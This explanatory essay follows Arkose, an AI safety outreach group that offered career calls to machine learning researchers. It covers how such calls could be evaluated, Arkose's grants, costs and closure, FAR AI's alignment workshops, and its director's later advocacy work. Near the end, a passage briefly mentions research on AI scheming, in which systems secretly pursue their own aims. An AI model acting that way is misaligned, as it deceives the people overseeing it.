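Arkose's evidence mainly lacks a comparison group of similar researchers who did not have a call. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to help animals, created such a group in a trial in 2020 and 2021. It randomly selected 68 of 134 applicants to invite to a one-hour career call and told the rest that it could not offer them one. Sixty-two calls took place. Six months after people applied, the charity asked both groups about their attitudes, plans and actions, and it later checked their jobs on LinkedIn.

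The invited group did better on most measures, with about one in ten more people reporting a new role they thought would help them help animals. But more people in the control group failed to complete the second survey, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data, it found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The charity had also predicted larger effects than it found. The trial is therefore only tentative evidence that career calls work, and its participants, unlike most of Arkose's, had all asked for help. It does show that a small organisation can run an experiment on its own calls.

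Arkose's response rate is too low for the simplest experiment, which would be to email a random half of its list of authors and compare what the two halves do. Suppose that 10% of researchers would take up safety work within 18 months without a call, and 25% would with one. If only 2.3% of those emailed have a call, the share taking up safety work will be about a third of a percentage point higher in the emailed half. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need roughly 240,000 authors. Even at 500 emails a week, Arkose could have sent at most about 39,000 in its 18 months.

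Randomising people who have already agreed to a call would take far fewer participants. About 200 would be enough to detect the same effect, and Arkose spoke to 311. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 10% to 15%, would still take nearly 1,400. Inviting a professor to talk and then refusing would also be rude, and it could damage the field's reputation, which Arkose wanted to avoid. A programme could instead offer some people a call straight away and others a call six months later, but it could then compare the groups only over those six months. Or it could give everyone a call and randomise the extras, such as a second conversation or an introduction to an expert. That would not show whether the first call works, but it would help a small staff decide how to use its spare hours.

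Arkose would also have needed outcomes that do not depend on who fills in a form. Thomas-Walters suggests checking whether people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after a programme's decision, and whether they have published, because both are largely visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Many of Arkose's participants were academics who would keep their posts, so papers and grants are better measures for them than jobs. Comparing when participants published their first safety paper with when similar researchers did so without a call would also measure acceleration directly.

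The programme should write down which kinds of paper count before looking at the results, or it will be tempted to include any paper with "safety" in the title. The person who applies that definition should not know who had a call. Experts could then rate the papers for quality and relevance to catastrophic risk, also without knowing who had a call. This would take longer than a feedback form, and a paper begun after a call might not appear for a year or more. A programme with 18 months of funding would need to start collecting data with its first call and arrange for someone to finish the analysis if it closed.

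## Why Arkose closed and what outreach has followed

Arkose received its only known large grant before it had held any calls. Two years later it could not get another, although funders were spending heavily on other kinds of field-building.

### The grant and the appeal

In the first half of 2023, six evaluators judged applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of two donors, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Each evaluator estimated how much good each organisation would do with more money. An algorithm then divided the money by following each evaluator's priorities in turn, and the donors could adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $683,000 for Arkose, the tenth largest of 30 amounts. The fund warned that some recommended grants might never go through, so Arkose may have received less.

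The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them mildly like. Arkose therefore probably had a strong supporter in 2023, but the grant does not show that funders in general were enthusiastic.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) did not name Arkose in its recommendations for the second half of that year, which included awards by another programme, Lightspeed Grants. Later lists, the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), also omit it. The fund does not list unsuccessful applicants, so these lists do not show when Arkose applied. But Arkose wrote in June 2025 that over the past year it had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. The fund continued to support MATS, the training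 programme that referred people to Arkose, recommending $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025.

In April 2024, Open Philanthropy, another major funder, backed a different way to reach researchers by recommending $1.8 million over two years for FAR AI's events, outreach and other field-building programmes (Open Philanthropy, *FAR AI*, 2024). There appears to be no public record of a similar grant to Arkose.

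In May 2025, Arkose asked for at least $200,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding website that would refund donors if the appeal missed its minimum. Together with Arkose's reserves, the money would have paid for another year at its current size, in which it expected to hold 300 to 800 more calls. One person expressed interest in pledging $8,000 if the total came close to the minimum. Arkose announced its closure in June.

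### What a call cost

Arkose did not publish its accounts, so any estimate of its costs depends on assumptions.

| Basis | Money | Calls | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 grant, if Arkose received and spent all of it and had no other income | $683,000 | 311 | $2,200 |
| 2025 appeal, highest target | $200,000 | 800 | $250 |
| 2025 appeal, lowest target | $200,000 | 300 | $667 |
| 2025 appeal, at Arkose's past pace | $200,000 | 207 | $970 |

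The 2023 figure is high partly because it includes the cost of setting up the organisation and maintaining its public resources. The figures for the appeal are too low because they leave out the reserves Arkose would also have spent. Those reserves were probably small compared with a year's costs, since Arkose warned that it might have to close within weeks.

The targets were also ambitious. Arkose had been speaking to about 207 people a year, so 300 calls would have meant working almost 1.5 times as fast, and 800 nearly four times as fast. With 500 emails a week and the 1.7% response rate it had after the change of director, Arkose would have received about 440 responses in a year. To reach 800 calls, it would have needed much better emails or hundreds of referrals.

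The August 2024 answers suggest that the average call brought someone's involvement forward by a month, if people who did not answer count as zero. On that estimate, the $2,200 Arkose spent per call bought about one month of involvement. A senior researcher's monthly salary is several times $2,200, but comparing the two overstates the value of Arkose's spending, because a month of involvement might mean a few hours of reading each week.

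### What funders told Arkose

In May 2025 Arkose said several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their bar. In June, when a reader asked why funders had not found the project appealing, it replied that it had received very little feedback and often none. These statements are compatible, since a funder can tell an applicant that it narrowly missed without explaining what would have made the difference. With little money left and little idea of what funders wanted, Arkose decided not to overhaul its programme to please them.

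Money for field-building was not scarce overall. Asya Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Arkose's minimum request was about 0.13% of that.

However, much of the money comes from a small group of donors. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes a "tight circle" of funders with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Funders who know one another and rely on similar evidence are likely to reach similar conclusions. Several near misses may therefore reflect one shared doubt about Arkose, and an applicant in that position gains little by approaching another funder in the same circle.

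### The risk of putting senior researchers off

Arkose guessed that funders might have worried that poor outreach could make senior people less interested in AI safety. It stressed that this was only a guess and that there were probably several reasons.

Funders know about this risk. Bergal writes that field-building can do harm by, among other ways, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. There was some reason for concern in Arkose's case, since Gates's pilot survey had aggravated 2 of its 28 readers. Established academics can also react badly to the safety community's style. Transformer quotes Krueger as writing that some ideas popular on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, lead such academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where people know little and are most confident. A badly informed caller could confirm that impression.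 Roughly 98% of the people Arkose emailed did not respond, so nobody knows how many of them found the invitation irritating.

But other evidence suggests this was not the main reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended the first grant only months after Gates had published the pilot's discouraging results. A funder who expected Arkose to do harm would also have had little reason to call it close to the funding bar. Bergal believes the benefits of past field-building have probably outweighed the harms substantially, and expects most projects run by thoughtful people who know the field well to do good. Funders may have thought that Gates, who had a Stanford research post and years of experience with such conversations, fit this description better than a successor they knew less well. Nobody has said so publicly, and participants reported similar results after calls with either caller.

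A simpler explanation is that funders had stronger evidence for other programmes. In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Unprompted, 25% named a university group among their top four influences and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Bergal warns that the sample was ad hoc and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before Arkose existed. The survey also covered only people who were in the field or seemed likely to join it, so it doesn't measure how often a programme fails. Still, a funder relying on it would have had more reason to support student groups than emails to professors.

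The same essay gives some support for one-to-one calls. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at university persuaded him to stop waiting until he was certain about a career in AI safety. The call also led to introductions that gave him a clearer picture of the work. But Nanda had been interested in these ideas since his teens, and Bergal chose his story as an example of success. He also had not yet settled on a career when he took the call, unlike the people Arkose had to persuade.

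Bergal's main argument for field-building also applies better to students than to professors. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a whole career on AI safety can nearly double their own lifetime impact. A call that gets a professor involved one to three months sooner multiplies impact far less, unless the professor would otherwise never have become involved.

One commenter on the closing announcement accepted that funders have good reasons not to explain every rejection, but wished they had said more about this one. The commenter did not think any other organisation was filling Arkose's niche.

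### FAR AI's workshops

FAR AI's series of Alignment Workshops began before Arkose closed and has since been the largest documented effort to bring established researchers together around AI safety. After leaving the day-to-day running of Arkose, Gates joined FAR AI and later led its event programming as Head of Content.

FAR AI holds many of the workshops alongside the main machine learning conferences. Its page for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the intended participants as top machine learning researchers, AI practitioners and policy experts. The attendance figures below come from FAR AI's accounts of the events: *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026: What We Learned* (2026).

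| Workshop | Date | Conference nearby | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | Over 150 |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | None mentioned | More than 200 |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | ICML | Nearly 200 |

These four events had about 850 attendances in total, while Arkose spoke to 311 people in 18 months. The two numbers measure different things, because many people probably attended more than one workshop and many already worked on safety. Speakers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. FAR AI does not appear to have published the number of participants who were new to the field or a survey of what participants did afterwards.

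At a workshop, unlike on a call, participants can hear AI researchers present experiments to their peers, which respondents to Gates's pilot survey had asked for. The San Diego programme also included a panel of leading funders of alignment research. Bergal suspects that events, especially in-person ones with others at a similar career stage, often lead people to take a career change seriously after a period of detached interest.

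In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, one newcomer to the London workshop reports having far more conversations than planned and finding people willing to talk regardless of seniority. They attribute this partly to selective admissions, which meant participants trusted one another from the start, and partly to an app for arranging meetings. Talks of about ten minutes gave them a quick survey of current research.

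The same selectivity limits whom the workshops can reach. FAR AI invites people to submit an expression of interest, which a researcher who has never heard of AI safety is unlikely to do. Arkose initiated contact with such researchers. A call could introduce them to the field, and a workshop could follow. Brad Knox, the professor whose testimonial appeared on Arkose's website, also praises the workshops on FAR AI's *Events* page, though this does not show that Arkose led him to attend.

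There is no clear public evidence that anyone has resumed Arkose's direct email outreach. Neither FAR AI's accounts of its workshops nor Bergal's list of major grantees mentions a programme that writes to conference authors and offers them individual calls. A small programme could easily exist without appearing in either, so anyone planning to restart this work should first ask funders and Arkose's former staff whether one does.

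Funders do seem interested in the people Arkose served. Bergal's 2026 list of promising projects includes introductory workshops on AI risk for academics and other elite audiences, and programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area. A successor might therefore find it easier to raise money for calls as part of an event than as a separate service. It may also have more funders to approach. Few other funders supported AI safety when the Long-Term Future Fund began doing so in 2017, but *Closing the LTFF* explains that other grantmakers now run large programmes for field-building and career changes.

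### Whether growing interest makes outreach unnecessary

Interest in AI safety has grown most visibly among people early in their careers. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. These applicants need experienced supervisors, so a professor who takes up safety research may now help the field more than when students were scarce.

But some professors are moving into safety research without any outreach. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe write that academics who study language processing have embraced mechanistic interpretability because students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to. A call adds little for a professor whose students are already asking to work on safety. It is likely to add more in subjects further from language models, where researchers may have no such students.

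Growing interest should also make the conversations easier, because callers can point to interested colleagues and conference papers they could not have pointed to a few years ago. Arkose's response rate did not visibly rise as interest grew, though other changes at the time could have hidden an improvement.

Even researchers who are persuaded of the risks face obstacles. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. FAR AI's founder, Adam Gleave, said academic computer science is not set up to support the computing and engineering needed to train such models. For these researchers, help with computing or access to models may matter more than another introduction to the risks.

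Transformer's criticism of the field's insularity suggests another reason to approach established researchers, which is to have them examine safety research. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Other critics compare research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into what they saw. Christopher Summerfield of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute made a similar argument at FAR AI's London workshop. Arkose measured how soon people joined the field, so a professor who exposed a serious flaw in the field's methods but didn't join it might have counted as a failure.

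Readers of Bergal's essay also disagreed about whether new recruits will have time to contribute. One commenter thought that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability, and favored putting less effort into reaching beginners. If that is right, it makes more sense to recruit experienced researchers than students because they need less training, although AI may soon be able to do much of their work too. Another commenter replied that people often start doing useful work within a year. A third expected donations from Anthropic's staff to leave the field with more money but too few good people and projects to spend it on.

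### Gates's move to public advocacy

In January 2026, Gates founded Humans in Control, a grassroots group that campaigns for AI safeguards in the United States. It aims to make safeguards a significant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and eventually to secure an international agreement banning the development of superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams, and it focuses on states likely to vote early in the presidential primaries.

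Humans in Control (2026) names political will as the main bottleneck to achieving safeguards, whereas Arkose had named talent. The two groups had different goals, since Arkose wanted more technical research and Humans in Control wants governments to act. Humans in Control also says that an international agreement would need technical work on verification, so Gates's move is not evidence that they had come to think recruiting researchers was a mistake.

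People who care about job losses or children's safety may not want to organise around the danger of losing control of AI. Readers of Gates's pilot survey had raised this problem about gentle introductions to AI risk, and Humans in Control faces it too. The group tries to connect these concerns in its training and presentations, but said it was too early to judge whether volunteers would stay and build teams without close supervision.

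On 10 August 2026 Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign group 350.org, succeeded Gates as executive director. Humans in Control said its work was now to build and manage a grassroots organisation over several years, which Warnow had much more experience of doing. Gates would continue to support the group while looking for a role that suited them better.
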